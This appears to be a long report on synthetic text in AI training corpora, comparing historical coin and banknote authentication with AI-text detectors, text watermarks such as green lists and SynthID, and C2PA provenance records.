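The experiment measured visits, and an author can keep writing for years after visits fall. The best evidence that lost traffic leads people to stop writing is a handful of cases. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% in three years, and that at least three businesses invited to a Google event for web creators in 2024 have since closed. But publishers cut staff for many reasons, and the owners of the closed businesses may have kept writing elsewhere.

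Small sites may be most at risk. A study by Padilla, Lam and colleagues, which the same article describes, followed 2,041 Americans who began using chatbots in the tools' first year. Their searches didn't change for about five months, then fell by 21.7%. Traffic to the 500 largest sites held up, but it fell by 41.8% among the millions of small sites that together made up the bottom quarter of traffic. Visokay and colleagues found that most of the growth in synthetic text was also on obscure sites. Some owners may be responding to lost visitors by having a model write their pages, since few people would read what they spent time writing themselves.

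### Writing that moved out of sight

A programmer who stops posting on Stack Overflow may still be writing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Stack Overflow's Decline Signals a Bigger AI Knowledge Problem* suggests that expert knowledge may be moving to company documents and private groups on Slack and Discord. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that the comparison with Russian, Chinese and mathematics sites can't rule this out. If so, some of the text that seems to have gone unwritten is being withheld, and a company could later license it.

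Stack Overflow rejects talk of its death. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company argues that knowledge hasn't disappeared and that people now get access to it differently. It has a commercial interest in saying so, since it sells a private version of its service and licenses its data to AI companies. Its archive survives, but old answers don't cover new software.

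Conversations with chatbots are also a new source of human text. A programmer who once posted a question now types it into ChatGPT, often with the code and the error message, and may come back to say that the suggested fix failed. An AI company that trains on its users' conversations can learn from these exchanges, but nobody else can. In The European's *Complex questions still need people, not machines, researchers find*, the researcher Dr Quinn warns that public knowledge is lost as questions move to private platforms. The researchers add that the questions left in public may be harder, which could raise the average quality of training data even as the amount shrinks.

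A conversation with a chatbot is also a poor replacement for a page on Stack Overflow, where one person asks a question, another answers it, and others vote or correct mistakes. In a chat, a person writes the question and a model generates the answer. If the model can't solve a problem with new software, the conversation records the problem, but it includes a solution only if the user finds one and tells the chatbot.

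## How coins and banknotes were authenticated

A reliable label would help human writers wherever synthetic text displaces their work by passing as human. Goldsmiths, mints and banks spent centuries making such labels for metal and paper. How well the labels worked depended on who checked them, who paid for mistakes and how hard they were to copy.

### Hallmarks

A shopper can't see how much copper a silver cup contains. In 1300 an English statute required the wardens of the goldsmiths' trade to test silverware before sale and stamp it with a leopard's head if it met the sterling standard of 92.5% silver. In the test, called an assay, the assayer scrapes a little metal from the cup, weighs it and melts it with lead in a dish of bone ash. The dish soaks up the lead and copper, and the assayer weighs the remaining silver, which for a sterling cup is 92.5% of the scrapings' original weight.

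A silversmith paid to have a cup tested and risked losing it, since the wardens could break up substandard work. Later buyers could check the stamp for free. From 1363 makers had to add their own mark, and from 1478 the assayers at Goldsmiths' Hall in London, which gave the hallmark its name, added a letter for the year. If a marked cup turned out to be substandard, the marks identified the smith and the official who had passed it.

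The hallmarking system has lasted, and London still has an assay office. But a hallmark is evidence only about the metal immediately around it, and some smiths cut the mark out of a small piece and soldered it into a larger one.

### Testing the mint itself

A mint could profit by putting too little silver in its coins, so it needed an outside check as well. The Royal Mint Museum's *Trial of the Pyx* traces one such check back to at least 1282. According to Encyclopedia of Money's *Trial of the Pyx (England)* (2015), the mint in 1485 set aside 1 shilling for each pound of gold it coined and 2 shillings for each hundred pounds of silver, so it sampled gold at fifty times the rate. The sample coins were kept in a box called the pyx. Three mint officials each held a different key to it, which made it hard for any one of them to swap the samples.

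The trial now takes place every year. A senior judge swears in a jury from the Goldsmiths' Company, which is independent of the mint. The jurors count the samples and weigh them, both in bulk and individually. Assayers then compare the metal with official plates of known purity. The law allows a small tolerance. The jury gives its verdict two or three months later.

The sample can be tiny compared with the mint's output. If 1% of coins were bad, 300 coins chosen at random and tested one by one would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one bad coin, whether the mint struck a million coins or a hundred million.

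The trial compares coins with the legal standard, so it gave no protection when Henry VIII lowered that standard. The Crown could call a trial every three months but did so much less often. According to The E-Sylum, a newsletter for coin collectors, a bad verdict once brought stiff punishments, but modern legislation mentions none.

### Milled edges and the recoinage of 1696

Hammered coins had uneven edges, so people could clip off slivers of silver and spend the rest at face value. From 1662 the Royal Mint struck silver coins by machine and decorated the edges, which made clipping obvious. Forgers responded by casting whole coins in moulds or stamping them with false dies, and forgeries made up about 10% of the currency by 1696, according to doc.surf's *Great Recoinage of 1696*.

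The new coins did little good while people still accepted the old ones at the same value. Narron and Skeie (2013) report in *Crisis Chronicles* that nearly half the silver was missing from England's circulating coins by 1695, yet tax collectors still took light coins.

In January 1696 Parliament ordered the replacement of the old silver money. People had until July to hand in their hammered coins. The London mint and five temporary country mints turned these into milled coins of the Elizabethan standard. *The Great Recoinage*, from the Oxford history project Newton and the Mint, gives the total output as £6.8 million, a quarter of it from the country mints.

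The government promised to cover the cost of the missing silver by taking light coins at face value for a time, but Birnie, in *Money, Banking, Public Finance*, writes that it managed this so badly that only the rich benefited. The state lost £2.7 million, about 40% of the value of the new coins, and paid for it with a tax on windows. Poorer people who missed the exchange bore their own losses.

The recoinage ended clipping, but dealers went on exporting heavy silver coins. A milled edge shows only that a coin is whole, so it did nothing to stop them.

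### Newton as prosecutor

Isaac Newton became Warden of the Mint in 1696, found that the job included catching counterfeiters, and asked the Treasury to relieve him of that duty. By his account, summarised in The Newton Project's *Catalogue Entry*, clipping had stopped, but counterfeiters driven out of London had only become more numerous elsewhere. A £40 reward for successful informers had made their testimony suspect, because a jury could think they were lying for the money.

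Prosecution had been badly funded from the start. Newton's *The Original & History of the Wardens prosecuting Clippers & Coyners*, published by The Newton Project, records that the Crown first let the warden's clerk keep seized tools, which turned out to be worthless, and later offered clippings and the property of convicts. Paying officials this way gives them a financial reason to convict people, whether or not they are guilty.

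The mint's own staff were also a risk. According to Newton's papers, an employee named James Hunter supplied two men with dies and marking engines. Parliament had made it treason to own such equipment, according to the Coins and History Foundation's *Sir Isaac Newton*. The Treasury refused Newton's request, and he went on to pursue William Chaloner, who was hanged in 1699 (Executed Today, 2009). How much the prosecutions reduced counterfeiting is hard to say, because the new coins also contributed to any fall.

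### A guidebook to bad banknotes

Before the 1860s, private banks issued most American paper money, each with its own designs. By 1863 about 1,600 banks were issuing notes. A shopkeeper had to judge whether a note was real and whether the bank could pay. Dillistin's *Bank note reporters and counterfeit detectors* describes the publications meant to help with both.

A bank note reporter listed the discount at which brokers would buy each bank's notes, along with descriptions of known fakes. An 1828 issue, described in the American Numismatic Society's *Mahlon Day's Originary Counterfeit Detecter, 1828*, listed a false $20 note that was shorter than the real one and had a fainter eagle. In 1853 a subscription to a Chicago reporter cost $1 a year for monthly issues and $4 for twice-weekly issues. The time spent checking notes was a greater burden than the subscription. A merchant might spend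 two or three minutes on one worn note, holding it up to the light to look for pinholes, because banks filed notes on pins and several tellers had probably accepted a note with many holes.

According to one guide, there were nearly 4,000 kinds of fraudulent note in 1859, and only a little over 200 were engraved imitations of real ones. Most of the rest were alterations. Criminals bought the well-engraved notes of failed banks for almost nothing, erased the bank's name and put in that of a sound one. The genuine engraving was evidence of the engraver's skill but did not show which bank had promised to pay. At least ten new altered or spurious notes appeared each week, so a subscriber to a monthly guide could be missing more than forty by the next issue.

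The publishers weren't always honest either. Connecticut's Litchfield Bank paid New York publishers $833.66 for favourable listings, according to its petitioners, and its cashier said an earlier owner had agreed to pay them $1,000 not to expose the bank. In 1859 an Indiana swindler said his associates had paid one publisher $1,900, at a time when a year's subscription to the monthly edition of the Chicago reporter cost $1. One struggling dealer complained in 1843 that reporters made things worse, because shopkeepers who relied on them took less care.

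A shopkeeper who accepted a fake usually bore the loss, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1825 that a bank that accepted fakes of its own notes did too. In 1819 the Bank of the State of Georgia had credited another bank for 98 notes on which someone had raised the amounts, turning fives into fifties and tens into hundreds. It noticed 19 days later and asked for the extra $6,210 back. The Court ruled against it because a bank "is bound to know its own paper". The Georgia bank had a register of the number, letter and amount of every note it had issued, and could have caught the fraud by checking it. The ruling put the loss on the party that could check most easily.

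### Redemption at par

The Suffolk Bank of Boston dealt with the shopkeeper's other problem, whether the issuing bank would pay. From 1825 to 1858 it ran a system that redeemed member banks' notes at full value. Most New England banks had joined by the early 1830s. According to *The Suffolk System* (Clement, 2010), members had to keep an interest-free deposit equal to 2% of their capital. In return they could hold less gold and silver, and their notes passed at par throughout the region.

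When a member bank failed, the Suffolk alone bore the loss on any of that bank's notes and loans it held. Members owed the Suffolk about $1 million on average in the 1850s, roughly as much as its capital, so it watched them closely. If a member lent recklessly, the Suffolk could demand repayment or present the member's notes for coin. About 6.8% of banks failed in four New England states under the system, compared with 14.5% in four other eastern states. The gap may partly reflect other differences between the regions. Clement says the system was extraordinarily profitable and may have been a natural monopoly, so members may have paid more than they would have under competition.

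*Suffolk Bank System* puts the average life of a note at about five weeks. A note therefore returned roughly ten times a year to the bank that issued it, which was best able to recognise it. Boston banks branded fakes with the word "Counterfeit" using a hot iron. The Suffolk made good notes trade at par, but it didn't stop forgery. An 1853 list had 887 kinds of counterfeit and altered notes for New England.

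### Was a third of the money fake?

In the 1860s the federal government introduced national banknotes with common designs, and a tax drove the old state notes out of use, so people had far fewer designs to learn. Counterfeiters copied the new money too, and in 1865 the Treasury set up the Secret Service to catch them.

The U.S. Secret Service says on its website that nearly one-third of all currency was counterfeit by the end of the Civil War. The date attached to this figure varies between sources, which is a reason to doubt that it rests on a count. Nigh (2013), in the National Archives post *Follow the money*, gives more than a third before the war, while the U.S. Marshals Service gives a third by the 1860s. Some sources put the share as high as a half.

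The numismatic columnist Fred Reed traces the claim to William P. Wood, the first chief of the Secret Service. In The E-Sylum's *Fred Reed on the Big Lie About Counterfeiting in the U.S* (2011), he argues that Wood exaggerated the problem he had inherited to excuse his failure to solve it. Reed's tone is furious, and a motive to exaggerate doesn't establish the true share, but it is a good reason not to use the figure.

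The claim may also have seemed plausible because people confused the share of kinds of note that were fake with the share of notes that were fake. A common estimate is that there were 7,000 kinds of genuine note. With 4,000 kinds of fake, about 36% of all kinds were fraudulent, but in that figure a forgery that only one shopkeeper ever saw has the same weight as one that circulated widely in a city.

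Modern figures are far lower. The European Central Bank's press release *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports 14 counterfeits detected per million genuine notes. In Germany, according to the Bundesbank's *Loss arising from counterfeits falls significantly*, many counterfeits were easy to recognise, and some had "MovieMoney" printed on them.

### Why people check a fifty and not a one

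Quercioli and Smith (2015), in *The Economics of Counterfeiting*, explain how such low rates can persist when most people barely glance at their money. In their model, counterfeiters choose how good to make their fakes, and everyone else chooses how carefully to look. New counterfeiters enter as long as there is a profit, so in the end they just break even:

note's value × fakes made × share that pass = cost of production + expected punishment.

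Suppose a batch of 1,000 fakes costs $2,000, including the risk of prison. Fake twenties break even if 10% of them pass, and fake fives if 40% do. If shoppers checked twenties as casually as fives, counterfeiting twenties would be very profitable, more fakes would appear, and shoppers would look harder. Shoppers therefore check higher-value notes more carefully. In this example, a batch of fake $1 notes would lose money even if every one passed, so nobody makes them or needs to check for them.

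Counterfeiters also spend more on fakes of valuable notes, so real passing rates differ less than in the example. The data fit the general pattern. From 1990 to 2007, the public and banks found about 2 fakes a year for every million $1 notes in circulation, compared with 19 for $5 notes and 72 for $20 notes. Federal Reserve Banks, which examine notes after everyone else, caught a larger share of the fake $1 notes than of the fake $50 notes. Low-value fakes are usually the crudest, so they probably got that far because nobody had looked. Quercioli and Smith estimate that even for a $100 note, a little extra checking is worth only about a quarter of a cent.

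In the model, cheaper faking makes counterfeits more common. Scanners and printers produced 14% of the fake twenties found in circulation in 1995 and 88% in 1998. Over those years the police seized far fewer fakes for each one that reached the public. An easily visible feature can make counterfeits rarer. When Canada introduced multicoloured notes in the 1970s, the rate of fakes in circulation fell by 93% to 99%.

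Quercioli and Smith's model implies that there could be many fake web pages and very little checking. A page is worth very little, like a $1 note, but the note is safe mainly because faking it costs too much. A synthetic page costs almost nothing to make, and publishing one is rarely a crime. The comparison is loose, because Quercioli and Smith assume that only about one note in 10,000 is fake and warn that other effects matter at higher rates.

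A corpus builder can check text in bulk, which a shopper can't do with coins. At the book and model prices assumed earlier, a 1,000-word page costs about 10 cents if human and 1.3 cents if synthetic. Checking one page for a minute at $15 an hour would cost 25 cents, far more than the 9-cent difference in price. But for a million pages the difference is about $87,000, which would easily pay for a close look at 300 pages chosen at random, as in the Trial of the Pyx.

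### Five questions for any scheme

These cases suggest five questions to ask about a method of authenticating text:

1. What does a check cost against the stake? The stake is what the person checking stands to lose, which may be much less than the harm to later readers or models.
2. Does the mark sit on the good item or the bad one? A cheat has to forge a hallmark but would rather remove a brand that says "Counterfeit", so a missing brand proves little. A watermark in a model's output has the same weakness, because it marks the synthetic text.
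3. Who is liable for a false mark? Georgia's bank had $6,210 worth of reasons to consult its register next time. The publisher of a bank note reporter could recommend a worthless note and leave the shopkeeper with the loss.
4. Is the certifier itself sampled? A company that sells certified human text profits by letting synthetic text through, much as a mint profits from light coins, so somebody else should choose and test the samples.
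5. Can a holder redeem or reject the item? A Boston merchant could send a doubtful note back to its issuer. A company can't easily remove a bad document from a model it has already trained, so it needs to check before training, or have a contract that makes the seller pay.

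## Tests of detectors and text watermarks

A company that wants to keep synthetic text out of a corpus can run a detector over the documents or test them for watermarks. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's operator adds as the model writes and that a matching test can find later. Detectors work on text from any source, but the cheap ones still make many mistakes. Watermark tests hardly ever flag human text, but they find only text from models whose operators add watermarks.

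### How a detector learns

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, built a typical detector by training ModernBERT, a small language model, on MAGE, a public collection of human documents from ten fields and synthetic ones from 27 language models. The detector gave each document a number between 0 and 1, and training moved that number towards the correct label. The researchers held back a tenth of the documents for testing, and the detector labelled 94.8% of these correctly. Its accuracy fell to 86.1% on a test that used four new kinds of writing and synthetic text from GPT-4, none of which was in the training data.

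A detector looks better when the test resembles its training data. Open Pangram was nearly perfect on texts from its training collection, but it detected only 72% of the synthetic texts in RAID, a benchmark covering many models from about 2023. Visokay and colleagues calculate that including texts from the training collection would have raised its average detection rate on fully synthetic English from 72.5% to 89.9%.

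Binoculars needs no labelled examples. It divides a text's perplexity by a measure of how unlikely one language model's predictions are under another, and treats a low result as a sign of synthetic text.

Either kind of detector flags a document when its score crosses a threshold, and a threshold that catches more synthetic text also flags more human text. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the human texts in a benchmark, but the false positive rate on old English-language web pages was 4.5%, as mentioned earlier. The false positives clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates caused them. They were also more common on long pages (5.9%) than on medium-length ones (2.2%).

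### Recent results

The best detectors are now very good at identifying fully synthetic English text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram 4.1 and several general-purpose models on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. The general-purpose models were simply asked who had written each text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully synthetic documents. Among 9,687 human documents in English, Gemini flagged one as synthetic and Pangram flagged none.

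Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two commercial detectors on abstracts of academic papers. Neither flagged any of 306 abstracts from 2013–15. Pangram 3.2 caught about 97% of the new abstracts that a model wrote from the articles, and GPTZero caught about 85%.

| Detector | Tested by | Synthetic text caught | Human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
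| Open Pangram | Visokay and colleagues | 72% | 4.5% |
| Binoculars | Visokay and colleagues | 73% | 3.0% |
| Pangram 4 | Visokay and colleagues | 87% | 0.01% |
| Pangram 3.2 | Karr and colleagues | 97% | 0% |
| GPTZero | Karr and colleagues | 85% | 0% |
| Pangram 4.1 | Desai and colleagues | 97% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Desai and colleagues | 97% | 0.01% |

The 87% follows from how often Pangram 4 and Open Pangram caught the same RAID texts. It is probably too low for today's web, because RAID contains a lot of text from older models. Dolezal and colleagues found that an earlier Pangram version missed the output of the two oldest OpenAI models they tried, which few people use now. Pangram did well in two other studies. *IdeaLens* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 caught 97.3% of synthetic text on average over 19 evaluations, while ProseLens caught 98.9% and EditLens-3B, apparently the same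 detector as Open Pangram, caught 81.8%. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked seven detectors by accuracy and gave Pangram 0.982, GPTZero 0.909 and Originality.ai 0.897.

A detector with a zero in the last column may still make mistakes. Finding none in 9,687 documents is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.03%, and finding none in 306 is compatible with a rate of up to about 1%. Few of these tests are fully independent. One of Desai's co-authors works for Pangram and another for Google DeepMind, and Pangram let Visokay, Dolezal and Karr use its software.

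Accuracy also drops outside English. Open Pangram detected 36% of synthetic text in eight other languages, and Pangram 4 detected 71%. Very short texts are also hard to classify. In Dolezal's tests, Binoculars wrongly flagged 35% of the human texts of ten words or fewer.

People do much worse than the good detectors. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), admissions officers at an American master's programme judged whether essays were synthetic. Given one essay that GPTZero classified as synthetic and one that it classified as human, the officers would have picked out the synthetic one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

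### Writers working in a second language

Some early detectors were badly biased against non-native writers. According to the review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors in 2023 on essays by Chinese students for the TOEFL English exam. One detector flagged nearly 98% of them as AI-generated. The detectors rarely flagged essays by native speakers.

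Free detectors still give very different results. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 of them on manuscripts that non-native academics had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. Binoculars flagged almost none of the manuscripts, MAGE's detector flagged 16.7%, Fast-DetectGPT 25.2% and a RoBERTa classifier 93.1%. A simple measure of word predictability flagged all of them. The study had no native writers for comparison, so it isn't good evidence of bias against non-native writers. A detector that flags everything would presumably flag native writers too.

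After a native speaker corrected the English in the same manuscripts, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 31.6% of them instead of 25.2%, while MAGE's detector flagged 7.6% instead of 16.7%. The author and content of each manuscript hadn't changed, so both detectors were reacting to style, in opposite directions. One of the researchers works for the editing company.

Isley and colleagues tested GPTZero, a detector Park and colleagues didn't include, on nearly 7,500 applications. It flagged almost no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and its false positive rate was no higher for international applicants or for those who had taken an English exam. On this evidence, not all detectors have the bias that Liang found.

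### When a person and a model share the work

Detectors disagree more on mixed text, partly because people don't agree on how to classify it. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited older abstracts and 80% of the edited recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%.

Karr and colleagues describe these as light edits that a university might allow, and say that flagging them endangers honest students. But they asked the model for a rewrite that sounded more human-like, and didn't limit it to correcting grammar. Flagging such a text is arguably correct.

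Desai and colleagues faced the same problem of definition. Their benchmarks count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, although in the lightest case the model changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only if the changes are extensive enough. The correct label for a document can therefore differ between the two definitions, so the researchers left these texts out of Pangram's score.

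A corpus builder who needs facts has good reason to keep a rewritten abstract, because the findings still come from a person's research, but there is much less reason to keep it if the corpus lacks variety in human wording.

### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a builder has 1,000 documents, 100 of them synthetic, and a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. The detector catches 95 synthetic documents and misses 5. It also flags 9 of the 900 human ones. After removing the flagged documents, the builder has 896 left, and 5 of them (about 0.6%) are synthetic.

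If 350 of the documents are synthetic, roughly the share some studies find among new pages, the detector misses 17 or 18 of them, and about 2.6% of the documents it keeps are synthetic. The table shows the same calculation with measured error rates.

| Filter | Share left, from 100 synthetic | Human documents lost | Share left, from 350 synthetic | Human documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed: 95% caught, 1% false positives | 0.6% | 9 | 2.6% | 6–7 |
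| Pangram 4.1: 97%, about 0% | 0.3% | 0 | 1.6% | 0 |
| Open Pangram: 72%, 4.5% | 3.2% | 40–41 | 13.6% | 29 |
| Open Pangram, then Pangram 4 on what it flags | 3.3% | 0 | 14.2% | 0 |

The general rule is easiest to write in odds, the number of synthetic documents for each human one. With sensitivity s and false positive rate f,

odds after filtering = odds before × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − f).

For the assumed detector, the fraction is 0.05 ÷ 0.99, so filtering cuts the odds to about a twentieth of their original value. Because the false positive rate, f, is small, the purity of the kept set depends almost entirely on sensitivity. The false positive rate determines how much human text the builder throws away.

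The kind of human text a filter removes may matter more than the amount. A builder who filtered with Open Pangram would wrongly discard 28.5% of human pages that combine English with another language, but less than 5% of English-only ones. The filter would probably remove some rare content before training started, and rare content is also what model collapse destroys first.

Checking flagged pages with a second detector largely solves this problem. Pangram 4 cleared all of Open Pangram's false positives in Visokay's sample, so a builder could discard only the pages that both detectors flag. Synthetic pages that Open Pangram misses would still stay in.

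### The cost of checking a whole corpus

The accurate detectors are expensive at the scale of a training corpus. Pangram's standard price is 5 cents per 100 words. Desai and colleagues calculate that checking 1,000 documents of 751 words, the average length in their tests, would cost $376 with Pangram 4.1 and $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model. A trillion tokens is about a billion such documents, which would cost about $376 million to check with Pangram or $27 million with Sol. At the second-hand book prices assumed earlier, 751 words of human text cost about 7.5 cents, a fifth of what Pangram charges to check them. Large customers can probably negotiate a discount, but they would need a very big one to make checking a whole corpus practical.

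Open Pangram is free to download, and Visokay and colleagues ran it at about 30 pages a second. At that speed, a billion pages would take just over a year, or about four days on a hundred machines. The builder could then pay to run a better detector on only the pages Open Pangram flagged. If 100 of 1,000 documents were synthetic, the builder would pay for about 113 checks instead of 1,000.

Even a free and accurate filter may not be worth using. In the rough estimate from the children's stories, about four synthetic tokens were worth one original token. If that ratio held here, the 95 synthetic documents that the assumed detector removes would be worth about 24 human ones. With the 9 human documents also lost, the builder would give up the equivalent of 33. Filtering makes sense if the synthetic text does actual harm, or if the builder can train on only a limited number of tokens and has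 better text to use instead.

### Training on filtered text

Drayson and colleagues tested whether their detector could prevent collapse. They fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Wikipedia articles and repeated the process for nine more generations. In the main version, each generation's pool contained the original articles and an equal number of synthetic ones from the previous model, with no labels showing which were synthetic.

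Instead of deleting suspicious documents, they made them less likely to appear in the training set. If q is the detector's probability that a document is synthetic, the document's weight is proportional to

(1 − q)^b,

where b corrects for the detector's habit of calling too many things synthetic. With b = 1, a document at q = 0.1 is nine times as likely to be drawn as one at q = 0.9.

This prevented collapse in every case they tried, though the benefit varied. When GPT-2 sampled tokens from its full range of predictions, the final perplexity was 26% lower than with the unweighted pool. When it sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens, perplexity was 4% lower. For SmolLM2, it was about 2% lower.

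The reweighted models even did better than models trained only on the human articles, possibly because they trained on three times as many examples. The reweighted set contained one and a half times as many documents as the pool, counting repeats, whereas a perfect filter left only the human articles, which were half the pool.

The same study supports the suspicion that beam search exaggerated collapse in the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues. When SmolLM2 was trained on purely synthetic data, its perplexity rose from 13.4 to 88.9 over nine generations with beam search, but only to 14.8 with random sampling.

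Filtering can also remove too much text. In Myakala and colleagues' toy corpus, removing three-quarters of the pieces cut the model's recall of the facts from 100% to 75%. Both experiments used small models that had already been trained on other text, so neither shows how detector filtering would affect a large model trained from scratch.

### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed marking text through the choice of words. Before the model picks each token, the software uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a new green list and red list. The software then raises the scores of the green tokens slightly, so the model picks them more often. Readers still see ordinary prose, but anyone who knows the rule can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens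 without access to the model.

If γ is the green share of the vocabulary and T the number of tokens, unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens by chance. For a text with s green tokens, the test score is

z = (s − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which gives the excess in standard deviations. With γ = 0.5, a text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If it has 130, then z = 30 ÷ 7.1, or about 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high roughly once in 90,000 tries.

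The score grows with the square root of the text's length. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in this example, a text of 50 tokens scores only 2.1, which about one in 60 unmarked texts would reach by chance. A text of 800 tokens scores 8.5.

The software also leaves almost no watermark in text where the model has little choice of words, such as a well-known quotation. Suppose the software adds 2 to each green token's score, which multiplies its odds by about 7.4. If a green word and a red word were equally likely, the model will now pick the green one 88% of the time. But if the red word had a probability of 99.9%, the model will still pick it more than 99% of the time.

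Watermarks appeal to corpus builders mainly because the false positive rate follows from the detection formula, so it doesn't depend on whether the author writes like a chatbot or learned English as an adult. Very repetitive text is an exception, because the formula treats each token as independent. Editing a marked text weakens the watermark.

### SynthID-Text and its test on Gemini

Favouring green words changes what the model writes, and a strong preference can make the prose worse. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which largely avoids this by holding a tournament between words the model might have chosen anyway.

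In the simplest version, the software draws two tokens from the model's predictions. It uses a secret key and the preceding few tokens to assign every token in the vocabulary a random value of 0 or 1. It then outputs the drawn token with the higher value, breaking ties at random. Both draws are equally likely to be chosen, so averaged over all possible keys, each token keeps the probability the model gave it.

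The winners still leave a trace. Two different tokens both have the value 0 only a quarter of the time, so the winner has the value 1 three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time in unmarked text. If c is the chance that both draws produce the same token, the winner's average value is

0.5 + (1 − c) ÷ 4.

When the model is certain of the next word, c is 1 and the average stays at 0.5, so this method, like green lists, can't watermark predictable text.

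More rounds strengthen the pattern. Four draws allow two rounds, eight allow three, and each round uses a new set of random values. Thirty rounds would need about a billion draws for every token, so the software calculates the effect on the probabilities directly. To test a text, it averages the values over all tokens and rounds and checks whether the average is well above 0.5.

Google tested a text watermark on live traffic by sending a random share of requests to a watermarked version of its Gemini chatbot. Over about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates for the two versions differed by hundredths of a percentage point, which was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the watermark didn't noticeably annoy people, but weaker evidence that quality was unchanged, since most users never rate an answer. The experiment also didn't measure how much Gemini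 text a watermark test could find on the web.

Google is the clearest example of a large provider that watermarks its chatbot's text. It began with Gemini in 2024 and published the code that October. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had built a text watermark but not released it. Little of the web seems to carry a watermark that outsiders can check. Dolezal and colleagues, writing in April 2026, relied on detectors because no watermark was available for the pages they studied.

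### What an unmarked page proves

A watermark labels synthetic text, much as the Boston banks' "Counterfeit" brand labeled fakes, so an unmarked page may still come from a generator that doesn't use watermarks. A missing mark is stronger evidence of human authorship when more generators use them. In the example below, 350 of 1,000 documents are synthetic, and the test detects 95% of marked documents and never flags a human one.

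| Share of synthetic text from participating generators | Synthetic documents removed | Synthetic share of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35% |
| 50% | 166 | 22% |
| 90% | 299 | 7% |
| All | 333 | 2.6% |

The watermark does as well as the assumed detector did on its own only if every generator takes part. Partial participation still helps, because the builder can remove the marked pages while losing almost no human text. But a buyer still wouldn't accept the remaining collection as human.

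Providers have weak incentives to watermark their text. A company that does so helps everyone who builds a corpus, including its competitors, and it may lose customers who don't want others to recognise their text as synthetic. In an OpenAI survey that the Wall Street Journal described, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added a watermark and a rival didn't. New legal duties to mark synthetic text could change these incentives.

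A watermarking law would be much harder to apply to open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. The developer may publish a watermark with the model, but the person running the model decides whether to use the watermark. A watermark test cannot distinguish unmarked output from human writing.

One private benefit of watermarking is that a company can keep its own output out of its training data, though this benefit may be shrinking. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the company behind 98% of unwatermarked texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For texts from the other eight developers, including makers of open-weight models such as Moonshot and Alibaba, the best models were right at most 35% of the time.

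## Provenance standards and labelling laws in practice

Detectors and watermark tests look for traces of a model in a text's wording. A publisher can instead attach a signed record of where the text came from, and governments can require AI companies to mark what their systems write. Both approaches were developed mainly for images, audio and video, and have been awkward to apply to text.

### How a signed record works

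The best-known standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it grew out of an Adobe initiative and a project of the BBC and Microsoft, and in October 2023 Leica sold the first consumer camera that produced C2PA records.

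The specification, C2PA (2026), sets out what goes into a record. Suppose a newspaper publishes a report on a council meeting as a PDF. Its software first writes a few statements about the file, called assertions, such as which program created it. It then calculates a hash, a short string derived from the file's contents. The software lists the assertions and the hash in a claim and signs it with a secret key. Finally, it attaches a certificate in which an outside authority vouches that the key belongs to the newspaper.

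A reader's software repeats the calculation. If somebody has changed "nine votes" to "ten votes", the new hash won't match the signed one and the check will fail. A common type of hash has 256 bits, or about 10^77 possible values, so a forger has no realistic chance of finding a different report with the same hash and would have a much easier time stealing the key.

A new record can also build on earlier ones by listing previous versions of a file as "ingredients", along with inputs such as the prompt given to an AI system (C2PA, 2025). For mixed text this is better than a single label, because a buyer could see that a reporter wrote the draft and a model shortened it. But somebody has to record each step, and the scheme is voluntary.

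### What the signature leaves open

A valid provenance record is evidence that the holder of a key signed the file and that nobody has since changed the parts the hash covers, but not that a person wrote the words. A reporter could paste in a chatbot's account of a council meeting, and the newspaper's software would still sign it.

C2PA accepts this limit and says its records make no judgement about whether the provenance data is true. The specification has a "humanEntry" value, but it shows only that a person typed a statement in the record, not who wrote the article. The signer need not be a person either, since authorities on C2PA's trust list issue certificates to hardware and software. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), concludes that trust in the content depends on how much one trusts the signer.

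Provenance is easier to establish for photographs than for text. A camera can sign a picture as the sensor captures it, but a keyboard registers the same keystrokes whether the typist is composing a sentence or copying one from a chatbot. Even so, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could be made to sign an AI-generated image.

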